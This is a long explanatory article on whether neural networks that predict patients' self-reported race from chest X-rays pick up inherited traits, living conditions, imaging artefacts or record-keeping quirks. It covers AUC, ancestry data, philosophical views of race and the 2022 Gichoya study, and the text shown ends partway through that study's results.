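# Predicting Race from Medical Images: Do the Features Reflect Biology or Social Categories?

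## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Race prediction from medical images means using a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to infer a patient's racial category from an X-ray or other scan alone. The category is self-reported race, which the patient gave or staff entered in the hospital file. Radiologists do not infer race from scans. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) describes a common, largely unspoken view in the profession that race is almost impossible to identify from an image. On this view, reading scans is also "race agnostic", meaning that the patient's race makes no difference to the task. The study's networks nevertheless predicted race from chest X-rays, including X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training images, and the researchers could not find the part of the image responsible.

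A preprint of the study, *Reading Race* (2021), had already set off an argument about what this means. *Who Will Save Us From Racist AI?* (2021), an opinion piece in Quillette, argued that bodily traits generally differ on average between racial categories, so it should be no surprise if an algorithm uses those differences. It allowed that the signal might turn out to be some unknown stand-in for race. Lee (2025), in *AI can guess racial categories from heart scans*, began from the premise that race is not a biological category, and took a similar result with heart scans to mean that such models absorb social patterns from their data. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, said in an interview with the university's institute for human-centred AI, *Hidden Racial Variables?* (2023), that there was no evidence of the networks picking up biological differences between groups. The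 anthropologist Alan Goodman suspected that the networks were picking up geographical differences. He guessed in Biometric Update's *Researchers question how AI system can determine race from X-rays* that a machine given people's geographic coordinates instead of race would do just as well: "You call this race. I call this geographical variation." The Next Web (2022) denied that the network detects race at all, arguing that it only predicts the labels in particular datasets.

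Hardly anyone in this debate disputes that the predictions match the records. The disagreement is over what in the image carries the information. A network's ability to predict a category from images of the body does not make that category biological. For example, a network might well distinguish coal miners from clerks by their lungs, though nobody inherits being a miner. A social category can also correlate with inherited traits, since people have long sorted one another partly by ancestry. Judging what the predictions reflect therefore requires some knowledge of how such a network learns, how researchers measure its success, and what else it could have picked up.

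### How a network learns to sort scans

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several classes. Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, which Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues (2018) explain for radiologists in *Convolutional neural networks*. The network receives an X-ray as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Its first layer slides a set of small grids of numbers, called kernels and typically three by three, across the image. At each position, it multiplies each number in the kernel by the pixel under it and adds up the nine products. For example, a kernel might have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. Over an evenly grey patch, the sum is 0. If the left column of pixels has brightness 50 and the right column 200, the sum is 450. A high sum therefore marks a vertical edge from dark to light,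 such as the border of the heart.

Later layers apply more kernels to the output of earlier ones and respond to increasingly complex patterns. The network eventually reduces the image to a list of numbers, often about a thousand, called its internal features. A final layer weights these features and uses them to calculate a probability for each class.

Nobody writes the kernels by hand; training sets them. The network receives a scan that already has a label, and returns its probabilities. A formula called the loss then scores how bad the answer was. With the usual choice, cross-entropy, the penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the correct label: about 0.11 if it gave 0.9, but 1.61 if it gave 0.2. The training procedure works out, for every adjustable number *w* in the network, how the loss *L* would change if *w* changed slightly, and moves *w* a small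 step the other way:

*w* becomes *w* − α · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here α sets the size of the step. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) describe a typical training set-up in *CheXpert*. They trained a network to report 14 observations, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, using labels that a program had extracted from radiologists' written reports. The network processed images of 320 × 320 pixels, 16 at a time, and went through the whole set three times, with about 14,000 rounds of adjustment per pass. Researchers can train a race classifier with a similar set-up by replacing these labels with race labels.

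The training procedure does not specify which cues the network should prefer. The network can use any regularity in the pixels that lowers the loss, and the resulting features need not correspond to anything that has a name. The radiologists' failure is weak evidence that there is nothing to see, because no radiologist has been trained on two hundred thousand X-rays labelled by race. *RadDiff* (2026), a paper about a tool for describing how two sets of images differ, notes that clinicians have no training in inferring race from X-rays.

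Researchers can also extract features from a network trained to detect disease and check whether they predict race. If they do, the network encodes race. Its diagnoses may not depend on that information, and *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) warns against inferring that they do just because the network encodes race.

These experiments repeatedly use two public collections of chest X-rays. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes the first, which holds 377,110 images of 65,379 patients who came to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2016. The second, CheXpert, by Irvin and colleagues, holds 224,316 images of 65,240 patients, taken at Stanford Hospital between 2002 and 2017. *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues,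 2024) re-released it with the radiologists' reports and details such as race, insurance type and body-mass index. Both collections come from American teaching hospitals, so a pattern that appears in both may not hold for patients elsewhere.

### Testing at home and at another hospital

A network can do well on its training images by memorising them, so researchers hold some images back. Yamashita and colleagues describe the usual division into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions of the network, and a test set that researchers should ideally use only once, at the end. All of a patient's images have to go in the same set. MIMIC-CXR has nearly six images per patient, and if one of a woman's X-rays is in the training set and another is in the test set, the network may get her race right by recognising her ribs.

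Internal testing uses the held-out part of the same collection. A good result means that the network has learned something more general than its training images, but the held-out patients still had the same machines, staff and record office as the training patients. External testing runs the network, unchanged, on scans from a different hospital. If its accuracy holds up, researchers say that the network transfers. Radiology networks often do worse on external tests. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, attribute this to differences in patients, disease rates, scanner hardware and imaging protocols.

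The word "validation" can mislead readers because researchers use it in different senses, a problem Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020) address in *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”*. For Yamashita and colleagues, the validation set is used to tune a network still in development. Suleman and colleagues, like most medical writers, use "external validation" for a test of the finished network at another site.

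When a network still predicts race accurately on images from other hospitals, researchers can rule out any explanation that depends only on a quirk of the first hospital, such as a style of lettering that only its technicians put on the images.

### What the AUC measures

A classifier gives each image a score, and the AUC ("area under the curve") is the usual measure of how well those scores separate two groups. It is the chance that a random member of a group gets a higher score for that group than a random non-member. The curve plots the share of members correctly flagged against the share of non-members wrongly flagged as the cut-off score changes.

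Suppose a network scores five patients for the category "Black". The two patients recorded as Black get 0.9 and 0.6, and the other three get 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each of the two with each of the three gives six pairs. The patient recorded as Black has the higher score in every pair except 0.6 and 0.7, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering would give 1.0. When a study has several racial categories, researchers can calculate an AUC for each category against everyone else.

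The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If all five scores were divided by ten, the AUC would still be 0.83, but the highest score would now be a probability of only 9 per cent. Scores are calibrated if they can be read as probabilities, so that about 80 in every 100 patients with a score of 0.8 belong to the group. Researchers have to check calibration separately.

The AUC also doesn't show how a network performs at a particular cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.65, the network above flags one member and one non-member; at 0.5, it flags both members and the same non-member. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), a comparison of 117 chest X-ray models, treats the AUC and the false positive rate, the share of people without a condition whom a model flags as having it, as different measurements. When a group is rare, most flags can be wrong even if the AUC is high.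 According to Gichoya and colleagues, Black patients make up just under 5 per cent of those in CheXpert. Among 1,000 patients, 50 of them Black, a network that correctly flags 90 per cent of the Black patients and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others produces 45 correct flags and 95 wrong ones. About two-thirds of its flags are wrong, yet its AUC can be above 0.95.

For the dispute about biology, the AUC's most important limitation is that it doesn't show what the network is responding to. A network that responds to bone density could have the same AUC as one that responds to letters in the corner of the image. When Johnson and colleagues had reviewers check a sample of MIMIC-CXR images for private information, some did contain text giving the patient's location in the hospital, such as "MICU" for medical intensive care unit.

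### Confounders, proxies and shortcuts

A confounder here is a factor linked to both race and the image that can make the two look directly connected. Drawing on Zou's interview with Stanford HAI, suppose that most of a city's Black patients live near one clinic, and that its staff take X-rays from a slightly different angle than other clinics do. Images of Black and white patients will then differ even if their chests do not, and the clinic is the confounder.

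A proxy is a measurable thing that predicts something else. MIT's *Artificial intelligence predicts patients’ race from their medical images* describes a program that used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for how ill the patient was. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients, so the program rated them healthier than equally sick white patients. A proxy for race might be a patient's type of insurance or the type of scanner used.

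A shortcut is a cue that a model relies on because it predicts the label in the training data, even though it is not a sign of the disease. Lee imagines a hospital that uses scanner A for severe cases of COVID-19 and scanner B for mild ones. A network trained there may learn to treat the visual traces of scanner A as a sign of severe illness, and will then underestimate how ill a severe patient is if that patient is scanned on B.

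The same feature can be both a proxy and a shortcut. In another of Zou's examples, one type of X-ray machine is used mostly where patients of a certain race live, while the training cases of lung disease come mostly from another type. The machine type is then a proxy for race and a shortcut for disease, and the network will tend to miss lung disease in people who live where the first type is used. Lee points out that race can itself become the shortcut if the disease is more common in one group and the network learns to recognize the group instead of the disease.

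### Four places the signal could come from

People who call the signal biological usually mean that it comes from inherited traits. Genes influence bone, build and skin, and some variants are more common among people whose ancestors came from a particular part of the world. According to Biometric Update, Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist and co-author of the 2022 study, speculated that scans might register melanin, the skin pigment, although human observers cannot see it there.

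Illness and living conditions also mark the body. *Reading Race* notes that Black patients have higher rates of diabetes, kidney disease and heart disease, and it adds the cumulative effects of societal bias and environmental stress. These marks are physical and would show up on any machine, even when their causes, such as bad air or heavy work, are not inherited. They are hard to tell apart from inherited traits from the image alone. *Reading Race* also lists bone mineral density, which is higher on average in Black than in white Americans, and a dense bone looks the same on an X-ray whether its density comes from genes, diet or labour.

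Image acquisition covers how staff took the picture and how software stored it, including the patient's position, the machine, the exposure, the brightness settings and the file processing. About a third of the MIMIC-CXR images come from portable machines, and Johnson and colleagues mention patients who were not well enough to stand for the standard view. If staff used portable machines more often for one racial group, the images would contain information about race unrelated to chest anatomy.

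Patient selection and record-keeping can create a racial signal before anyone takes a scan. A university hospital might draw its white patients from a wide region for major surgery, and its Black patients from the surrounding streets for everyday complaints. Its X-rays would then differ by race even if those of the general population did not. In *‘Reading Race’*, a *London Review of Books* article about the preprint, Taylor suspected that the mix of patients at the university hospitals might be unusual, or that the patients whose race is recorded might be untypical of the rest. The second is a real possibility in CheXpert, where Gichoya and colleagues report that the race of 28 per cent of patients is unknown.

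The signal may come from several sources. Training can combine several weak cues if together they lower the loss more than one cue does, and Gichoya and colleagues allow that a combination of features could explain part of their networks' performance. So if a network still predicts race after researchers remove one cue, it can do so without that cue, but it may have used the cue when it was available.

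## Race, genetic ancestry and the label in the hospital record

A race classifier learns to reproduce the race recorded in a patient's hospital file. Writers debating what it has found conflate that entry with the patient's genetic ancestry and standing in society, but the three may not match. A woman might grow up in a Black family in Memphis, have DNA that mostly resembles that of European reference samples, and be recorded as "other" by a hurried clerk.

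The label in the patient's hospital record is her self-reported race. Her genetic ancestry is a DNA-based estimate of how much of her genome resembles that of reference populations. Her race as a social status is the position that other people and institutions give her by treating her as Black. *Racial categories in machine learning* (2018) traces that status to visible features, class, supposed origins and state policy, all of which vary with time and place. It concludes that racial statistics do not supply a stable "ground truth", meaning the correct answers against which people score a model.

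### How the label reaches the file

Most hospital race categories in the United States come from a 1997 federal standard, which lists five races: White, Asian, Black or African American, American Indian or Alaska Native, and Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander. A separate question asks whether a person is Hispanic or Latino. A 2024 revision added "Middle Eastern or North African" (Were, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models Related to Health*). *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* (Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen, 2025) quotes the revision's warning that its categories are sociopolitical and do not define race biologically or genetically.

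Government agencies interpret the same racial categories differently. Malinowska and Serpico (2023) point out in *Epistemological Pitfalls in the Proxy Theory of Race* that the National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, treat the categories as a mainly socio-political construct. The Food and Drug Administration, which approves drugs, treats races as populations with common ancestors from particular regions.

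Hospital staff then have to record a racial category for each patient. *Insights from the Biorepository and Integrative Genomics pediatric resource* (Buonaiuto, Marsico and colleagues, 2025) covers 13,152 patients in Tennessee, most of them children. Admission staff there pick the patient's answer from a drop-down list, and the researchers later had to correct inaccurate or inappropriate entries. Elsewhere, staff may not ask. Tsalidis and colleagues cite research in which clerks judged race from a patient's surname or appearance, and they report that many staff find the question uncomfortable. In the national survey behind *The influence of patient race on the use of diagnostic imaging*, hospital staff were instructed to record race "based on observation or the hospital’s usual practice or knowledge".

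*Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites a comparison of hospital records with patients' own answers, in which the records correctly identified 98.8 per cent of people who were not Black but only 70.9 per cent of those who were. Suppose that a fifth of a hospital's patients describe themselves as Black and that its records err at those rates. A network that always matched the patients' own answers would then have an AUC of only about 0.93 when tested against the records. A much higher AUC would suggest either that the records are more accurate than assumed or that the network has somehow learned to reproduce their errors.

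Hospital records lose the most detail for patients with more than one race. *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record* compared a survey of 561 patients at a Kansas City children's hospital with the hospital's files. In the survey, 26.8 per cent had two or more races or ethnicities, compared with 11.6 per cent in the files. Researchers who use such files often simplify them further. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* (Kidane Gebremeskel, Meeks and colleagues, 2026) describes "race bridging", in which an algorithm assigns a multiracial person to a single race. It predicts which "primary" race the person would choose, based on earlier surveys that made multiracial people pick one. Other researchers exclude multiracial people or put them all in one residual group.

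The 1997 standard treats "Hispanic" as an ethnicity that a person of any race can have, but many Hispanic patients do not identify with any of its race categories. Gouveia, Meeks and colleagues (2025), in *Subcontinental Genetic Diversity in the All of Us Research Program*, analysed 230,016 participants in a large American health study. Of those who chose none of the race categories, 92 per cent identified as Hispanic or Latino. *Practice-Based Insights into Adult Genetics*, a study of a genetics clinic, put all Hispanic patients into one group, whatever their race. Gichoya and colleagues left Hispanic patients out of their race-prediction study because the datasets recorded this group in different ways. They also left out groups with too few patients, such as Native Americans.

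Patients are often labelled "Other" because their race is unknown. Of the 930 patients in the genetics clinic's "Other" group, 679 were recorded as "unknown", 45 had declined to answer, and only 206 had an entry of "other" or "some other race". *Issues With Variability in Electronic Health Record Data About Race and Ethnicity* examined the records of 6.5 million people in a national COVID-19 database and found that 20.7 per cent of the race entries fitted none of the five standard categories. Race was missing for 11.3 per cent of patients, and 31 institutions had 29 different ways of marking it as missing.

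Race labels may not be missing at random. According to *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, the race data in MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection, cover only patients who spent time in intensive care, so about 100,000 X-rays of people who were seen only in the emergency department have no race label. A classifier trained on these labels therefore learns from people who were at some point very ill. This gives some support to the suspicion, raised in the *London Review of Books*, that patients with a recorded race are not typical.

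Some databases fill the gaps by imputation, estimating missing values from other information. Kidane Gebremeskel and colleagues describe an American method that takes a person's surname and address and uses census data on the racial make-up of people with that surname, and of that neighbourhood, to estimate the probability that the person belongs to each category. Databases that assign race indirectly often misclassify people from small groups. In one study of 24 states and Puerto Rico, pre-labelled datasets misclassified over 80 per cent of people who called themselves American Indian or Alaska Native. *Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System* warns that both imputing missing values and excluding patients with missing values can bias results.

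Studies of chest X-rays often drop patients whose recorded race is missing or falls outside the categories being studied. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* excluded patients with missing values where that applied, and *AI alignment in medical imaging* kept only images labelled "asian", "black" or "white" to balance the classes and keep training stable. These choices are reasonable for an engineer, but they remove many of the people whom racial categories fit worst, so an AUC from such a study applies to an easier population than the patients a hospital sees.

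### How well the label matches estimated ancestry

Software estimates ancestry by comparing a person's genetic variants, the places in the genome where people differ, with those of reference samples, and then finding the mixture of reference groups that fits best. The analyst chooses the groups. Buonaiuto and colleagues chose African, European, Indigenous American and East Asian because they wanted to estimate ancestry by continent and expected to find these four groups in a large American city. They kept only reference people whom a clustering program placed more than 99 per cent in a single group. The software can describe people with more mixed ancestry as combinations of these groups, but the reference samples that define the groups exclude them.

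The researchers then sorted patients into categories using a cut-off of 85 per cent. A child with 86 per cent African ancestry counts as African, while one with 84 per cent African and 16 per cent European ancestry counts as mixed. They acknowledge that any such threshold is arbitrary, since ancestry in their data varies continuously.

Categories of this kind can agree very closely with self-report. *A highly accurate risk factor-based XGBoost multiethnic model for identifying patients* (D'Antonio, Gonzalez Rivera and colleagues, 2025), a paper about skin cancer, compared the two for 232,282 participants in All of Us, the health study that Gouveia and colleagues also used.

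| Ancestry group assigned from DNA | Participants | Share whose self-report matched |
|---|---|---|
| European | 116,847 | 98.5% |
| Admixed American/Latino | 39,047 | 98.1% |
| East Asian | 5,225 | 96.8% |
| South Asian | 2,128 | 95.1% |
| African | 50,765 | 94.9% |
| Middle Eastern | 505 | 85.9% |
| Other | 17,765 | 12.5% |

The match rate for the "other" group is only 12.5 per cent because the group consists of people the software could not assign anywhere else, and few people think of themselves as "other". Members who called themselves African American had, on average, 47.2 per cent African and 18.4 per cent Admixed American ancestry. Those who called themselves white averaged 62.9 per cent European ancestry. These people gave ordinary answers to the race question but count as mismatches because their genomes did not fit clearly into one group. By the table's figures, the "other" group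 makes up 7.6 per cent of participants but about three-quarters of all mismatches.

Ancestry also varies widely within categories, even when agreement between categories is high. Gouveia and colleagues found that Black participants had on average 83 per cent African and 14 per cent European ancestry, but 483 of them, about 1 per cent, had at least half European ancestry. The average African share was 85.6 per cent among Black participants in South Carolina and 77.3 per cent in California. It varied far more among Hispanic participants, from 31.5 per cent in New York to 3.9 per cent in New Mexico, so a "Hispanic" label may describe very different populations in different hospitals.

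Relatives can have different race labels. Buonaiuto and colleagues used stretches of DNA inherited from a common ancestor to estimate how closely people were related, and found pairs as close as half-siblings or first cousins who had reported different races. Two first-degree relatives both reported being white, but the software classified one as African and the other as a mixture of African and European. Since staff entered the answers, some of these cases could be clerical errors. Others would be expected if people choose a race based on their family, their upbringing and how strangers treat them.

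Estimates of genetic ancestry can also differ between the companies that produce them. *Integrating genetic ancestry into clinical care* (Prettyman, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) compared reports from two commercial companies for 451 participants in San Francisco. It measured agreement by taking the lower of the two percentages for each region and adding these up. For example, if one company reports 80 per cent European and 20 per cent Asian ancestry, and the other reports 60 per cent European, 30 per cent Asian and 10 per cent African, the agreement is 60 + 20 = 80 per cent. Across the participants, agreement averaged 58 per cent, and the lowest was zero.

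The team then compared patients' ancestry with the race in their hospital records, leaving out those marked "Mixed". The share of patients whose ancestry matched their recorded race by at least 90 per cent was 2.6 per cent by one company's estimates, 80 per cent by the other's, and 88 and 89 per cent by two estimates the researchers made themselves. The last three figures roughly agree, so the 2.6 per cent probably comes from how the first company defines its regions. The study's African group had only nine participants, too few to settle much about Black patients.

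The high figures in the table matter most for the X-ray dispute. If label and ancestry category coincide for about 95 per cent of the patients in a study, a network that had learned only to detect ancestry would predict race very well. A network that had learned only to detect differences in how Black and white Americans live might also do so, and the AUC alone would not distinguish the two. Geography makes ancestry and living conditions even harder to separate. Buonaiuto and colleagues mapped their patients by postal district and calculated a dissimilarity index, the share of one group that would have to move for the two groups to be spread evenly. The index was 0.67 between patients of European and African ancestry. People with similar DNA tended to live in the same places, so they shared air, housing and, very likely, clinics.

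### Most variation lies within groups, and sorting still works

Critics of biological race often cite the geneticist Richard Lewontin's 1972 calculation that the usual racial classification accounts for very little of human genetic diversity. Most of the variation lies between people of the same group. The finding has held up. Gouveia and colleagues put 93.4 per cent of the genetic variance in All of Us within racial and ethnic groups.

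A standard measure of the difference between groups is the fixation index, *F*ST. It compares *H*T, the chance that two gene copies drawn at random from everybody differ, with *H*S, the chance that two copies drawn from the same group differ:

*F*ST = (*H*T − *H*S) / *H*T

If a variant makes up 60 per cent of the copies in one group and 40 per cent in another group of equal size, its share across both groups is 50 per cent. Two random copies from the combined groups then differ with probability 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and two from the same group differ with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. Someone's group is a poor guide to which variant they carry in this example, where the index is (0.50 − 0.48) / 0.50 = 0.04. That is close to the average of 0.042 that Gouveia and colleagues found between American racial and ethnic groups.

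In 2003 the statistician A. W. F. Edwards replied that this reasoning treats markers one at a time and so leaves out the information they provide together. In the same example, the best guess about a person's group from one copy of one variant is right 60 per cent of the time. With 20 independent, equally informative variants, choosing the group that more of them point to, and tossing a coin for ties, is right about 81 per cent of the time. With 100 variants the figure is about 98 per cent, although each variant still has 96 per cent of its diversity within the groups. A neural network can succeed in the same way by combining many faint cues in an X-ray, so a high AUC does not require any single visible difference between Black and white patients' chests.

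Edwards's arithmetic is right, and defenders of the reality of race have relied on it ever since. Hochman, in *Janus-Faced Race*, answers that Lewontin never denied that people could be sorted. Lewontin asked how much diversity the classification explains, and "very little" is still the correct answer. This defence is slightly too generous to Lewontin, who also concluded that racial classification was "of virtually no genetic or taxonomic significance", since taxonomy is partly about sorting.

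Hochman's argument that people are easy to sort into groups is more convincing. Being able to sort them shows that human variation has some structure, but not that these groups are the ones that matter. Kalewold (2025), in *Is Race (Minimally) Biologically real?*, cites a program that separates Chinese from Japanese people by their DNA, and notes that enough genetic markers can distinguish even families, though nobody considers every family a race. Forensic anthropologists can likewise sort skulls into the usual races and, with similar accuracy, into much finer groups.

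The clusters a program finds depend partly on how many the researchers request. In the best-known clustering study, from 2002, Noah Rosenberg and colleagues set their program to find five clusters, and it returned groups that roughly match the continents. When set to find two, such a program separates Africa from the rest of the world. Hochman adds that when researchers include more people from sub-Saharan Africa, the clusters stop resembling the conventional races.

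### What race might be

Philosophers call a grouping a natural kind if it marks a division in nature and supports many further inferences. Gold is the usual example, because anyone who knows that a lump is gold can infer its density, its melting point and how it will react with acids. Whether race is anything like a natural kind is a separate question from whether a program can detect it.

Michael Hardimon and Quayshawn Spencer defend a cautious version of the view that race is biologically real, which Kalewold calls minimalist biological realism. For Hardimon, a race is a group of people who differ from other groups in patterns of visible physical features, share an ancestry particular to the group, and originate from a distinctive place. This definition does not rank races or attribute a character to them. For Spencer, an entity is biologically real if it is useful and justified in a well-run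 research programme in biology. He argues that the five continental clusters meet this test in population genetics, and that they are the same groups as the races in the federal standard.

Kalewold objects that races of this kind are gerrymandered. A category can explain some things and still be a poor one if other categories explain them better. For example, the category of everything within three miles of the Eiffel Tower explains why goods there are priced in euros. Kalewold argues that race is an equally poor category in biology. Sickle-cell disease, lactose intolerance and even skin colour follow populations that are parts of races or span several of them. New populations form wherever people stop having children together, and a language barrier between neighbours can be enough. It would therefore be a remarkable coincidence if the continental scale were the one that explained most differences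 in disease.

A minimalist realist can reply that the account was never meant to provide such explanations. Spencer claims only that races are real enough for scientists to use, and says explicitly that his theory does not imply that they differ in medically relevant genes. Kalewold answers that a category which explains almost nothing beyond its own clusters should not be ranked with *neuron* or *enzyme*. The disagreement is then about how much a category must explain to count as biologically real, which X-ray experiments will not settle.

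Social constructionists hold that race is real but created by society. Were and colleagues take this view when they call race a social construct with no biological basis. Hochman distinguishes two versions of it. In the first, races are social kinds defined by relations between groups, much as a slave is someone treated as another person's property. In the second, race is a status that people confer on one another, as they confer value on banknotes. Hochman objects that the first version counts too many groups as races. In seventeenth-century Scotland, coal miners were legally bound to their employers, passed this condition on to their children and faced contemptuous stereotypes, yet nobody thinks they were a race. He objects that the second version leaves too little room for people to be wrong about who belongs to a race, since the same reasoning implies that the women hanged as witches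 really were witches.

Hochman himself is an anti-realist about race. He holds that there are no races, only racialized groups, which are groups that people mistakenly believe to be biological races. Kaplan (2024), in *Race and Racialized Populations*, endorses this view. Hochman accepts that racism is real and can affect health, citing the higher rate of premature birth among Black Americans, which researchers attribute to environmental causes including racism. He objects only to the slogan that race thereby "becomes biology". In practice, his view can differ little from constructionism. The philosopher Sally Haslanger, a constructionist, says that races in the United States are racialized groups.

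None of the three positions implies anything about which features a network will detect in a chest X-ray. A minimalist realist can accept that the signal comes entirely from hospital equipment, and an anti-realist can accept that it comes from inherited bone structure, since Hochman does not deny that inherited traits vary between places. People who take the network's success as a refutation of social constructionism, or constructionism as proof that the network must be detecting social conditions, have not tested which features the network uses.

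### Whether to keep the categories

In *Position*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Doh, Höltgen and colleagues (2025) argue that machine learning should stop using fixed racial categories. They say these categories are American, transfer poorly to Europe and elsewhere, erase people of mixed race and perpetuate the idea that race is a biological essence. The paper's lay summary recommends replacing them with the traits that drive discrimination in a given setting, such as skin tone, facial features, language or nationality. Researchers would choose the traits together with the communities affected.

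A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that papers on fair algorithms used 14 different racial classification schemes, with no common standard. This gives some support to proposals to replace racial categories with more specific variables, an approach that suits some medical problems well. Were and colleagues mention pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin and perform worse on Black patients than on white patients. Skin tone is a more promising variable there than recorded race.

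However, a hospital that does not record race cannot find out whether it treats some racial groups worse. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) argues that replacing race with race-like categories sidesteps the problem, because people are disadvantaged as members of the existing categories, however arbitrary these are. Were and colleagues add that simply removing race from a model can do more harm than keeping it.

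Kidane Gebremeskel and colleagues describe two cases that show the harm done by inadequate ethnicity data. In Scotland, poor ethnicity records hid a 68 per cent higher risk from COVID-19 among White Gypsy/Travellers. In the Netherlands, officials long used country of birth in place of ethnicity, so the statistics did not identify the grandchildren of immigrants, whatever discrimination they faced. The old Dutch scheme was also a poor proxy for ethnicity, classing Afrikaners of Dutch descent as non-Western and people of Japanese background as Western.

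Much of the disagreement eases once the purpose of the category is clear. Malinowska and Serpico distinguish using race as a proxy for biological differences from using it to track inequality. They argue against the first use in genetics, and the evidence on ancestry above supports them, since researchers with access to DNA can measure ancestry directly. Tracking inequality requires the social categories that affect how people treat one another. Doh and colleagues' proposal also has a practical limit for scans. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert include race labels for many of their patients, but researchers cannot go back and measure the skin tone of people who came to an emergency department in 2011.

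### Bodily features and inherited features

A race label can reveal a difference between groups of patients, or between their X-rays, without showing where the difference comes from. A physical feature need not be inherited. The premature births in Hochman's example are physical events whether or not any gene relevant to them differs between Black and white mothers. Heavy work and untreated illness can also leave marks in a chest, and a network that detected those marks would be detecting effects of how people had lived.

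An inherited feature can also be more common in one racial group than another without making race a biological category. Sickle-cell disease, for example, is more common among Black Americans than white Americans, so it would help a classifier predict the label. But the variant that causes it is rare in many African populations and present in some populations in India and around the Mediterranean, so its distribution does not match racial categories.

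## The 2022 study: race predicted from scans, and at other hospitals

Most of the argument about race prediction goes back to one project. In July 2021 a team led by Judy Gichoya, of Emory University's radiology department, posted the preprint *Reading Race*, and in May 2022 The Lancet Digital Health published a revised version. In an Emory news article, also called *Reading Race*, Gichoya recalls that some editors objected to releasing such findings before peer review. The team had also released its code, hoping others would spot anything it had missed. Peer review then required more experiments, according to the trade-press article *Potential for Racial Bias in AI Algorithms for Radiology*, but the conclusion stayed the same. Some figures and claims changed between the two versions, and a few of those changes affect how much the study shows.

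Earlier research had found that networks for reading chest X-rays made more mistakes on some racial groups than on others, and Gichoya and colleagues wanted to know whether such networks could recognise race at all. They had little earlier evidence to draw on. They mention one network for grading arthritis in knee X-rays that could not identify patients' race, and another that could distinguish American patients' chest X-rays from Chinese patients'.

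### The scans and the networks

The team used nine collections of images. Three contain chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, and one from Emory's hospitals in Atlanta. These three hold about 680,000 images of about 209,000 people. In the Atlanta collection, 47 per cent of patients are Black, compared with 17 per cent in Boston and 5 per cent at Stanford.

The other six collections are smaller. Three contain chest CT scans, which show the body as a stack of cross-sectional slices. They cover 512 participants in a national lung-cancer screening trial, 560 Emory patients and 254 Stanford patients. The remaining three contain mammograms of 27,160 Emory patients, side-on neck X-rays of 997 more, and 691 hand X-rays from an atlas for judging children's bone age.

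Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct, shaped both by how others see a person and by how the person identifies. Hospital records show at best how patients identify, so the team used self-reported race as a proxy. On chest X-rays, the networks classified patients as Asian, Black or White. The other datasets had too few Asian patients or none, so there the networks only distinguished Black from White patients.

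For chest X-rays, the team used three standard, widely available network designs (ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0), which differ mainly in size and in how their layers connect. They took the code from a popular public library. Each network had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, so it did not have to learn basic features such as edges from scratch. The team shrank the X-rays to between 224 and 320 pixels a side. During training, they randomly mirrored the images, rotated them by up to 15 degrees, and zoomed in or out by up to 10 per cent. These changes make it harder for a network to rely on the exact position of something, such as a letter in a corner. Nothing in the method is specific to race, so any laboratory with race labels could follow it.

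### Accuracy at home and at other hospitals

The table gives the AUCs from the journal version. For chest X-rays, each range covers the three racial categories.

| Type of scan | Training images from | AUC on held-out patients, same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | Boston | 0.98–0.99 | Stanford 0.95–0.96; Atlanta 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest X-ray | Stanford | 0.98 | Boston 0.96–0.97; Atlanta 0.92–0.97 |
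| Chest X-ray | Atlanta | 0.97–0.99 | Boston 0.96–0.97; Stanford 0.95–0.97 |
| Chest CT | Screening trial | 0.96 | Atlanta 0.87; Stanford 0.90 |
| Mammogram | Atlanta | 0.81 | no test |
| Neck X-ray | Atlanta | 0.91 | no test |
| Hand X-ray | Children's hand atlas | 0.87 | no test |

The chest X-ray networks lost only a little accuracy at other hospitals, but when an AUC is close to 1, a small fall can mean a large relative increase in errors. On Stanford's patients, the Boston network rated a Black patient less likely to be Black than a non-Black patient in 3.8 per cent of pairs, compared with 2.0 per cent for the network trained at Stanford. The weakest results were for Asian patients in Atlanta, where the Atlanta network misordered 3.1 per cent of pairs and the Boston and Stanford networks each misordered about 8.5 per cent. A shortage of Asian patients in training cannot fully explain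 this, since Stanford's collection has more than twice as many as Atlanta's. "Asian" covers people from very different parts of the world, so the label may describe different populations at Stanford and in Atlanta, but the study has no data to test this.

The confidence intervals for chest X-rays are narrow. For example, the Boston network's AUC for Black patients at Stanford has an interval of 0.957 to 0.966. These intervals account for chance variation in which patients were in the test set, but not for variation between hospitals. The X-rays came from three hospitals, all American academic centres.

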